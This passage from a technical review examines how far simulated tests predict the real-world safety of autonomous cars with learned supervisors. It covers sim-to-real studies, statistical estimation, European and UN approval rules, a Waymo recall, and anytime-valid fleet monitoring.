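4. On the road, the supervisor has the information it had in simulation.
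5. The fallback works on a physical car.

### Crash rates and rankings

How closely the premises must hold depends on the claim. A claim about an absolute rate, such as one crash per 10,000 km, requires all of them to be accurate. A ranking, such as "the car crashes less with the supervisor than without it", still holds if an error affects both systems equally. If simulated crash rates are always half the real ones, a simulated fall from 4% to 2% corresponds to a real fall from 8% to 4%, so the ranking and the relative reduction are right even though both rates are wrong.

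Experiments with robot arms suggest that simulation often predicts the ranking of policies better than their success rates. *DREAM* (2026) compared three control policies on two tasks, both on a robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its surroundings. Simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but the simulation ranked the policies correctly in both tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, and a strong correlation between the two. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that preserving rankings and patterns of failure matters more than matching success rates.

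Correlation alone does not show whether a ranking is right, so *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses the mean maximum rank violation. With $x_i$ as the real score of system $i$ and $y_i$ as its simulated score, it is

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{simulation orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\big]$$

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 50% of real trials, and the simulator swaps the order of the first two. Those two each contribute 10 points, the gap between their real success rates, and the third contributes none, so the average is 6.7 points. Swapping the last two would give 20 points, because their real success rates are 30 points apart. In *DREAM* the value was zero for both tasks, meaning the simulator ranked the policies correctly, though a random order of three policies would be right one time in six.

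Using simulation to predict how a supervised car will rank against an unsupervised one on the road is harder than using it to rank similar robot policies. The fourth and fifth premises concern the supervisor and its fallback, which the unsupervised car does not have. An error in either premise affects only the supervised car's results and can reverse the ranking.

### The mix of situations and the reactions of other drivers

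The wrong mix of situations can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a supervisor lowers the crash rate from 20% to 5% in drives where another car cuts in sharply, but its unnecessary braking raises the crash rate from 0.1% to 0.3% in all other drives.

| Share of drives with a sharp cut-in | Crash rate, agent alone | Crash rate, with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| One in two (test) | 10.05% | 2.65% |
| One in 1,000 (road) | 0.12% | 0.30% |

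The supervisor prevents about three quarters of the crashes in the test but makes the car two and a half times as likely to crash on the road. Reweighting the test results to match natural traffic would show this, as would reporting the crash rate for each kind of situation.

The reactions of other drivers matter most when the supervisor brakes. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second hits the first whenever its driver's reaction time is longer than the time gap between them. With a one-second gap, a simulated driver who reacts in half a second stops in time, but a person who needs a second and a half does not. A simulator whose drivers react faster than people do therefore makes sudden braking look safer than it is. Simple replay makes it look more dangerous than it is, because the car behind does not react at all.

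Whether simulated road users react can change which scenarios look dangerous. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared simulations of recorded nuPlan drives in which road users either followed a fixed path or reacted. At intersections, the correlation between the two kinds of simulation was only about 0.43 on whether time to collision fell below one second. Because both are simulations, this correlation does not show which is closer to real traffic.

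### The same scenario in a simulator and on a track

The most direct way to test whether simulated failures predict real ones is to run the same scenarios in simulation and with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a Lincoln sedan on a test track in California and a detailed digital copy of the track. The car used Apollo, an open-source driving system with learned object detection, not a reinforcement learning agent. It turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped out, hesitated and walked on. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road.

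The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. About 2% of the versions were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The researchers then chose seven versions for the track and ran them 23 times in total.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe runs on the track | Safe runs on the track |
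|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 versions) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 versions) | 1 | 14 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended with the car hitting the dummy. Simulation clearly helped predict which versions were dangerous. If it had no predictive value and the runs were independent, a result this favourable would occur less than 1% of the time.

The table is much weaker evidence about absolute rates. Applying its proportions to all the simulated versions gives

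$$0.02\times\frac{5}{8}+0.98\times\frac{1}{15}\approx 0.013+0.065=0.078$$

That would make 7.8% of versions unsafe on the track, about four times the simulated share, and more than 80% of those unsafe versions would have passed in simulation. The true figure is probably lower. The 6.5% is based on a single run, and ten of the 15 runs in the second row used versions that Fremont and colleagues had chosen because they were close to unsafe ones. All five runs of the clearly safe versions were safe, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Estimating the absolute rate accurately would require many more track runs of scenes that look harmless. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs.

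Individual runs could differ greatly from their simulated counterparts. In the single unsafe run of a "safe" version, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. In five track runs of another version, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Some of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand after a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 0.9 to 1.4 m on average, and from each other by 0.2 to 0.4 m.

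The paper attributes four of the six unsafe runs to planning software that kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead. In the collision, the car had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

### Sensors and exact positions

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) later isolated the effect of the sensors. It used a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle that *Mind the Gap!* (2021) had also used to compare virtual and physical tests. Each of two systems drove the car around indoor tracks with obstacles. The modular system located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The end-to-end system was a neural network that had learned by imitation to steer from camera images.

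The researchers tested both systems in full simulation and in reality, and in two set-ups in between. In the first, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data with simulated objects added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track. Neither system failed on an easy layout. The other results were as follows:

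| Test | System | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder layout | End-to-end | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder layout | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder layout, the system that did better in simulation did worse in reality. In the unfamiliar room, one system always failed and another never did, but simulation showed no difference between them. The rates are rough because the samples are small and cover only a few layouts, but they show that a ranking from simulation can be wrong.

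Using real sensor data made the test results match the real-world results, while using a real car with simulated sensors helped much less. Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles on the harder layout. The system completed all eight simulated runs and all eight real-world runs, so errors in locating the obstacles must have caused the four earlier real-world failures.

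Many simulated supervisors have this advantage. The distance rule in CPSS and the stopping-distance rule of Yan and colleagues both take their measurements directly from the simulator. Even modest measurement errors would change their decisions. If a car is 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s, the true time to collision is 4 seconds, but sensor errors of up to 2 m and 1 m/s can produce estimates from 3.0 to 5.5 seconds. A supervisor that brakes below 3.5 seconds would sometimes brake unnecessarily here, and similar errors would sometimes make it brake too late when braking was needed.

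Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, show how much worse an agent can perform without exact information about its surroundings. They took three methods for training reinforcement learning agents in CARLA, all of which gave the agent a perfect overhead map. They replaced this map with one estimated from a single front camera, and replaced direct steering and pedal commands with a target speed and curvature that a controller can execute on any vehicle. After the agents trained further with the new inputs, their success rates fell to between 20% and 27% of routes in tests that were still entirely in simulation. These rates are imprecise because they come from ten routes and one trained agent per method.

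For one of the three agents, collisions per kilometre rose from 11.3 to 25.7, even though its collision rate during training fell from 0.85 to 0.33. The average distance per episode also fell, from 320 m to 72 m. Huang and colleagues attribute the apparent gain in safety mainly to shorter and more cautious episodes.

They also transferred a CARLA-trained agent to a full-size electric van, with no training on real driving data. The van followed another vehicle, avoided obstacles and handled stop signs. A hand-written safety layer capped its speed at 15 km/h in initial testing and kept it within 0.8 m of the lane centre, and a safety driver could take over at any time. These low-speed drives are a proof of concept and are far too few to estimate a crash rate.

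### Braking on a physical car

A fallback such as emergency braking depends on the tyres, the road surface and the delay before the brakes respond. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 16 m. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 32 m, and a delay of 0.3 seconds adds another 4 m. A supervisor that intervenes at the last possible moment in simulation will brake too late on such a road. Intervening earlier avoids this but causes more false alarms. Simulators can leave out braking distance altogether, as in the pedestrian test of Guerin and colleagues, where the car stopped instantly.

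Lambertenghi and colleagues measured such differences by sending identical commands to their small car and its simulated twin. At the same throttle setting, the simulated car travelled 30% farther. Its left turns had an average radius of about 1.0 m, compared with 1.8 m for the real car. In the braking test, the two cars stopped in nearly the same distance, 0.16 m in simulation and 0.18 m in reality, because two errors cancelled out. The simulated car braked less sharply, but it was also moving a third more slowly when it began to brake. From the real car's speed, it would have needed about 0.35 m to stop. The errors would not cancel out in a test at a different speed.

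Simulated results for a supervisor that steers or changes lanes depend on the simulator's models of the tyres and steering as well as the brakes. Straight-line braking is therefore easier to check on a track before trusting the simulated result.

### Training on the car itself

Training on the physical vehicle removes part of the gap between simulation and reality, and a supervisor can make this practical by preventing crashes while the agent learns. Evans, Betz and colleagues tried this with a one-tenth-scale racing car in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*. They used a hand-written, model-based supervisor and removed it before testing, so their results describe how the trained agents drove on their own, not how a supervisor performs at runtime.

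Before training, the researchers calculated every position and heading from which the car could stay on the track indefinitely. At each step, the supervisor used a model of the car to predict where the agent's steering would take it. If the predicted state was not one of these, a conventional controller steered the car back towards the centre line. The agent lost one point for each intervention and received no other reward. Starting from random weights, it learned to drive in two laps, or about ten minutes. The baseline agent was rewarded for progress and trained in simulation for 30,000 steps, during which it crashed.

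The table lists the baseline first and the agent trained with the supervisor second. Both drove on the training track and on a smaller, unfamiliar one.

| Test | Distance driven (m) | Lap time (s) | Mean steering angle (radians) | Total curvature (per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training track, simulation | 65.0 → 59.8 | 32.8 → 31.1 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 274.6 → 34.2 |
| Training track, reality | 65.7 → 61.6 | 35.5 → 32.5 | 0.22 → 0.06 | 207.5 → 86.3 |
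| New track, simulation | 17.0 → 15.6 | 12.9 → 11.1 | 0.36 → 0.11 | 119.1 → 44.9 |
| New track, reality | 18.8 → 17.3 | 12.8 → 10.1 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 86.6 → 49.3 |

The methods rank the same in simulation and reality on every measure, but the size of the advantage differs. On the training track, the baseline's path had eight times as much curvature as the other method's in simulation, but only 2.4 times as much in reality. In the paper's text, 65.0 and 59.8 m are distances on the physical car, but in its table they appear under simulation.

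Evans and colleagues report collisions only for simulated laps. On the Monaco track, for instance, agents trained with the supervisor completed 95% of laps, compared with 70% for conventionally trained agents. They give no crash rate for the physical car, so the experiment shows that smoother driving transferred, but not whether the reduction in crashes did. The two agents in that experiment also differed in their rewards, how they were trained and where. Training an agent in simulation with the same supervisor and reward, then moving it to the car, would have shown how much of the advantage came from avoiding the gap between simulation and reality.

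### Tests with a human driver and with recorded drives

Some experiments use physical equipment or real recordings but do not let the tested system drive. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for driving systems built on language models that also process images. The guard combines learned perception with logical rules, such as slowing down when a cyclist approaches, and uses the last few time steps as well as the present one. If the model's action breaks an active rule, the guard adds a written warning to the model's instructions and prompts it for a new action. The driving model is not a reinforcement learning agent.

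For what the paper calls a physical-world evaluation, an experienced driver used a vehicle simulator connected to a CARLA scene in which a pedestrian suddenly ran into the lane. The researchers afterwards gave recordings of this to the model with and without the guard, running 20 trials in each condition.

| Condition | Collision rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 35% | 7 of 20 |
| Model alone | 65% | 13 of 20 |
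| Model with guard | 40% | 8 of 20 |

The model never controlled the car. Zhang and colleagues counted a collision if neither the model nor the guard called for a stop in the last 2.5 seconds before the recorded collision time. A call to stop half a second before impact counts as a success, although a car at 50 km/h needs more than a second of warning. The guard can also lower the collision count but cannot raise it, because unnecessary stops are not penalized. Even without these problems, 20 trials would be too few, because a difference at least as large as 13 against 8 would occur about 20% of the time if the guard had no effect and the trials were independent. The comparison with the human driver is even weaker, because only the human had to brake in time.

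In *CATPlan*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a learned collision predictor on recordings of real traffic, using two planners, VAD and UniAD, that had learned largely by imitating human drivers. The predictor uses a planning network's internal signals to estimate whether the planned path will lead to a collision, which here means coming too close to the recorded path of another road user. With the threshold set to catch half of these collisions, 45.6% of the predictor's alerts were correct for VAD and 31.3% for UniAD.

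The researchers also trained and tested the same design on simulated emergencies, where its precision was higher. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows why this comparison is misleading.

| Data | Share of plans labelled as collisions | Precision when catching half of them | Safe plans with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated emergencies | 46% | 67.5% | about 20% |
| Real recordings, VAD | 6.2% | 45.6% | about 4% |
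| Real recordings, UniAD | 8% | 31.3% | about 10% |

The predictor raised fewer false alarms per safe plan on real recordings, but its precision was lower because collisions were much less common there.

Xiong and colleagues also found that the predictor was almost perfect on simulated test data from the same driving sequences as its training data, but much worse on new sequences. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's predictor, which helped most learners on one collection of real drives but harmed two on another, may have had the same difficulty. This problem is not specific to simulation, so a supervisor trained entirely on real recordings could still fail on an unfamiliar road.

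Errors on recorded data also correlate only weakly with driving performance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared the two in several simulated towns and found a weaker correlation than earlier work had. Giving more weight to moments when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13%. The researchers also checked the pattern on a small physical vehicle.

### Combining many simulated drives with a few real ones

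If researchers have some scenarios with both a real and a simulated result, they can use a large number of extra simulated drives to sharpen the real estimate. Luo and colleagues do this with control variates, an established statistical technique. With $n$ paired drives and $k$ drives that exist only in simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\bar F-\beta\,(\bar G_{\text{paired}}-\bar G_{\text{extra}})$$

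Here $\bar F$ is the average real result, $\bar G_{\text{paired}}$ is the average simulated result on the same drives, and $\bar G_{\text{extra}}$ is the average on the other simulated drives. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the correction.

Suppose 12 of 100 real drives include a near miss. In simulation, the same 100 scenarios produce 15 near misses, while 900 others produce them at a rate of 10%, which suggests that the 100 real drives were harder than usual. With $\beta=0.8$, the corrected estimate is 12% − 0.8 × (15% − 10%) = 8%. The simulated rates can both be off by the same constant without affecting this estimate, because the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

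What it does need is a high correlation, $\rho$, between the real and simulated results of the same drives. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

For 100 paired drives and 900 simulated ones, this gives:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Remaining variance | Real drives needed for the same precision without simulation |
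|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 101 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 129 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 369 |
| 0.99 | 12% | 848 |

A moderate correlation removes little variance because the correlation is squared. For crashes, the correlation depends on whether the same drives end in a crash in simulation and on the road. Suppose 20 of 1,000 real drives end in a crash. One simulator also produces 20 crashes, but only 10 are in the same drives. Its crash rate is exactly right, but the correlation is 0.49, so even unlimited simulation would remove only 24% of the variance. A second simulator produces 40 crashes, including one in each of the 20 drives that crashed on the road. Its crash rate is twice the true value, but the correlation is 0.70, so unlimited simulation would remove 49% of the variance.

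Luo and colleagues found a far higher correlation, 0.995, in a test on real roads. Their simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and they compared how close the car came to another vehicle at intersections in the simulated and real drives. Combining 138 real drives with 781 additional simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have given alone. For a walking robot's ability to keep to a commanded speed, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation added almost no precision. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, but fitting it used 50 of the 200 real tests, so the variance of the estimate fell by only 6%.

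The correlation is also specific to the system tested. All the paired road data came from one driving policy, so the simulated car was likely to behave much as the recorded one had. When a supervisor brakes, the car departs from the recorded drive, and the outcome depends more on how other drivers react and how well the brakes work. Engineers would need new paired drives with the supervisor switched on before relying on the correlation.

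Crashes remain the hardest quantity to estimate with this method. It estimates averages and assumes that the drives are a fair sample of the conditions of interest, but engineers often collect unusual ones. If none of the 138 real drives contains a crash, researchers cannot calculate the correlation for crashes. They can use distances or near misses instead, but they then need separate evidence of how closely those relate to crashes. Staged tests with dummies, like those on the California track, can produce real collisions without hurting anyone, at about 25 runs a day.

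## What simulation can contribute to a decision to deploy

A company that wants to put driverless cars on the road has to argue that they are safe enough, and simulated tests supply only part of the evidence. The company usually makes this argument in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of new United Nations rules, defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

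A safety case begins with a claim about a stated use, for example that a car has at most three crashes per million km in one city, in dry weather and at no more than 50 km/h. For a supervised agent, that claim could rest on five smaller ones:

| Supporting claim | Evidence from simulation | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone crashes no more often than a stated rate | Many drives in natural traffic | Road tests with a safety driver |
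| The supervisor prevents a stated share of those crashes | Drives with the supervisor on and off | Staged hazards on a track |
| Interventions rarely cause crashes | Sudden braking in dense traffic | Interventions during road tests |
| The simulator is accurate enough for these purposes | None | The same scenes on a track and in simulation |
| The operator would soon notice if a claim were wrong | Practice with artificial faults | Monitoring after release |

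Uncertainty about the supervisor can easily account for most of the uncertainty in the supervised car's crash rate. Suppose tests put the agent's own crash rate between 8 and 12 per million km and the supervisor's coverage between 60% and 90%. If interventions cause no crashes, the supervised car has between 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 and 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 crashes per million km, so it may or may not meet the limit of three. Even if engineers knew the agent's own rate was exactly 10, the range would still be 1 to 4. They would learn more from better measurements of coverage than from more driving without the supervisor.

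Restricting the conditions of use can make the safety case easier to argue. The crash predictor of Nair and colleagues missed more than half of the unsafe cases in rain, but that weakness matters less if the safety case covers only dry weather. The operator then has to show that it can get its cars off the road before rain starts.

### What each kind of claim requires

| Claim | What simulation can contribute | What else is necessary |
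|---|---|---|
| A particular failure can happen | One simulated crash is enough to identify it | A repeat on a track or with real sensor data, to rule out a flaw in the simulator |
| A new version is worse on known scenarios | Strong evidence, if both versions drive the same scenarios | An investigation of each new failure |
| One design crashes less than another under stated conditions | Good evidence for the simulated conditions, given enough training runs | Tests with real sensors and brakes, to check that the ranking holds |
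| The crash rate is below a stated limit | An estimate that depends on the traffic model and the simulator | Paired real and simulated drives, and a very large amount of road driving |
| No serious failure remains | No proof, only a list of the failures found so far | No amount of testing is enough, so operators need limits on use and monitoring |

Simulation gives stronger grounds for blocking a release than for approving one. Suppose two versions of a supervised agent drive the same 1,000 scenarios. The new version crashes in ten that the old one passed, and passes two in which the old one crashed. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Engineers would be right to hold back the new version. Even a single new collision with a pedestrian would justify investigating. If the new version had no new crashes, engineers would know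 only that it was no worse on those 1,000 scenarios.

Finding and fixing failures may also do little to reduce the overall failure rate when there are many rare kinds. If a car has 100 unknown kinds of failure, and each happens once in 10 million km, together they cause one failure every 100,000 km. A perfectly realistic test of one million km would reveal about ten kinds. Fixing all ten would leave about 90, and the car would still fail about once every 110,000 km.

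### Simulation in European approval rules

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation, track tests and road tests, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. These rules come from the original text, and the Commission amended the annex on testing in March 2026.

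Some of these tests would check whether a supervisor both avoids hazards and refrains from braking unnecessarily. The car must avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. It must also not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A supervisor that braked hard for every object would pass the tests with dummies but fail the one with the manhole lid. The tests must also confirm that the car does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking its lane with too many emergency stops.

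Before a manufacturer can rely on simulated results, it has to show that its simulation tools are credible. This assessment has four main parts:

1. The manufacturer describes the tools, their assumptions and their limits, and explains what it will use them for.
2. It checks the code for errors, estimates the numerical errors and identifies the inputs that affect the results most.
3. It compares simulated and real values of measures such as detection rate, time to collision and the moment when braking begins.
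4. It estimates the remaining uncertainty and, where necessary, adds a safety margin to the simulated results.

The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook", and the authority may run physical tests to check it. If a simulation involves chance, the manufacturer must measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive does not repeat runs exactly by default.

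The regulation leaves the manufacturer to choose how closely simulation must match reality and to justify that threshold for the purpose of the test. Suppose, in matching track and simulated runs, a supervisor starts braking 0.4 seconds later on the track on average, and 0.8 seconds later in the worst runs. At 50 km/h, a car travels 5.6 m in 0.4 seconds and 11 m in 0.8. A cautious manufacturer would delay the supervisor's braking by 0.8 seconds in all its simulated tests and count only the crashes the supervisor still prevented.

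These rules on testing, simulation and reporting apply equally to learned and hand-written components. A learned supervisor has to pass the same tests as the rest of the car, but the rules do not require figures for its coverage or for the variation between training runs.

### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. These are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries with other systems can also adopt. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release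 than on strict pass/fail tests. His remarks are in the session reports on the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* page of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, also centres on a safety case.

Adoption does not make the rules law everywhere. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that has signed the agreement behind the global regulation is expected to start its own process for taking up all or part of it, but may decline if it tells the forum why. Published dates for Regulation No. 185 conflict. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says it enters into force in late July 2026, while *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives a deadline of January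 2027.

The UN rules combine virtual, track and road tests. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. They would also have to describe how a driving system responds to failures, including its fallback and any "diversity of systems". A supervisor with its own sensors could be part of that description, but the proposal does not mention learned supervisors.

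The UN's work on AI is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group identify the problems raised by driving systems that consist of a single AI model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan was concerned that engineers cannot easily see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. All three concerns also apply to a supervisor that is a neural network. According to the same source, a UN reference document on AI is due in June 2027, and in late 2026 officials were still discussing when virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules.

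### A failure that appeared after release

Waymo's account of a 2025 recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), shows how a driverless-taxi operator combines testing with evidence from the road. The case concerns a complete driving system, not specifically a learned supervisor.

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and the new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, some cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, but the software wrongly classified them as obstructing the bus, and they drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before. Because the failure came from combining the feature with the new prediction method, a test of either one alone could have missed it.

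The first known case was identified through field monitoring rather than pre-release testing. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved a correction outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls "successful validation". Waymo does not specify how much of that validation took place in simulation.

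The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it pointed out that the cars' collision-avoidance sensors and software had kept working as they passed the buses. It is reasonable to argue that this layer of protection remained, but a supervisor that predicts only collisions has no basis for stopping a car from illegally passing a school bus if no child is in view.

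When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, which Texas authorities had asked it to do (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Eleven months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

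These figures show that violations continued after the fix, but not whether the fix made them less frequent. The period from the fix to the start of the inquiry, although it included the summer holidays, was more than five times as long as the period in which the faulty software was widespread. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the weekly number had dropped considerably. The useful measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the fix.

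Other recalls also followed unusual road conditions. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. In another case, NHTSA warned that Waymo's software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. All affected cars had this interim update by 20 April 2026. Such limits can reduce the risk before engineers find and test a software fix.

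### Monitoring that is valid at any time

An operator monitoring its fleet wants to check the data constantly and act as soon as something looks wrong, but ordinary significance tests are not designed for repeated checking. If an operator runs 20 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If it retests the accumulated data each week instead, the tests are no longer independent because they share data, but the chance of at least one false alarm still grows with every test.

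*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* describes a test that avoids this problem. A barrier certificate is a function $B(x)$ that gives each state $x$ a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and must not rise on average from one step to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t\big]\le B(x_t)$$

If a learned certificate satisfies its rule everywhere in the safe region, the probability of ever leaving that region is at most the starting score. The certificate may violate the rule because its training data missed some states or because the real system behaves differently from the simulated one.

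The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the score will rise. After $t$ steps, the gambler has

$$M_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\Big(1+\lambda_{s-1}\big[B(x_s)-B(x_{s-1})\big]\Big)$$

where $\lambda_{s-1}$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the next score is known. If the bet is 3 and the score rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the money grows by 15%. If the score falls to 0.15 instead, the money shrinks by 15%. The bet can never exceed $1/B$, so the gambler cannot go into debt.

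If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair or unfavorable to the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one unit into 20. So the monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches 20. The 5% limit on false alarms applies to the whole episode, however often anyone checks the result. For a different false-alarm limit $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$.

The size of the bets affects how well the monitor detects a bad certificate. One simple strategy makes $M_t$ equal to the current score divided by the starting score. If the score starts at 0.02, the monitor raises the alarm when it reaches 0.4, but if it starts at 0.1, the score must reach 2. The paper's adaptive strategy bets more when recent scores have been rising and stops betting when they have been falling. In a test where a disturbance had made the certificate invalid, the adaptive monitor raised alarms more than 5% of the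 time from 82% of starting states, compared with 18% for the simple one. On two systems with valid certificates, its highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%.

The researchers also used the monitor to stop a robot arm with artificial faults, such as commands rotated by 90 degrees. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 runs. The researchers tried three thresholds, which start at different values but end at the same one.

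| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 83 |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 65 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| Lower at the start | 27% | 19 |

Stopping earlier prevented more failures but weakened the guarantee against false alarms, although no fault-free run raised one. Some faults moved the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. A car can also get into danger too quickly for this kind of test, so the monitor cannot replace a supervisor that reacts to the present situation.

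An alarm means that the certificate no longer describes the system correctly, not that a crash is coming. In one test system, 47% of runs raised an alarm but none left the safe region.

A risk critic like the one in *Recovery RL* could serve as the danger score if its discount factor is 1, because an accurate score should then not rise on average while the same policy is driving. With a smaller discount factor, even an accurate score rises on average as the danger gets closer, so the test would need a correction.

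### From one drive to a whole fleet

The monitor resets to 1 at the start of each episode, so its false-alarm limit applies to each episode separately. At the 5% limit, a fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day could have up to 500 false alarms a day. Dividing the 5% among the 10,000 drives would solve this, but it would raise the threshold from 20 to 200,000, and the monitor would miss many more problems.

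For rare events, an operator can instead carry the evidence over from one drive to the next. Suppose a safety case claims that a car illegally passes a stopped school bus in at most one encounter in 1,000. The operator starts with $M=1$ and updates it after every encounter:

$$M\;\leftarrow\;M\times\begin{cases}0.002/0.001=2 & \text{if the car passes illegally}\\ 0.998/0.999\approx0.999 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

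If the claim is true, $M$ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the operator checks it after every bus. If the true rate is one in 500, the alarm comes after roughly 8,500 encounters on average, compared with about 550 if the rate is one in 100. The test can detect a serious fault fairly quickly, but it needs a lot of driving to detect a doubling in the rate of a rare event.

Such a test depends on good records. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and submit a yearly report that gives rates per hour or kilometre and shows that the system performs on the road as it did before approval. The regulation's definition of less serious events includes emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision, which would cover many of a supervisor's interventions.

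### Does every change require a new test of the whole system?

A small change can affect parts of the system that nobody altered, which is the case for retesting everything. Waymo's school-bus failure is an example, as is the fall in coverage that Terrosi and colleagues found when only the agent had changed. Such effects are harder to rule out with neural networks, because retraining a network can alter its response to any situation, whereas in hand-written software engineers can often trace which functions depend on a changed line.

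One argument against requiring full approval for every update is that it would delay repairs. Waymo finished installing its first school-bus fix 18 days after deciding to deploy it. A long approval process would have kept the faulty software on the road longer, but it might also have revealed that the fix was incomplete. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, testing, updates and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid re-approving each model update.

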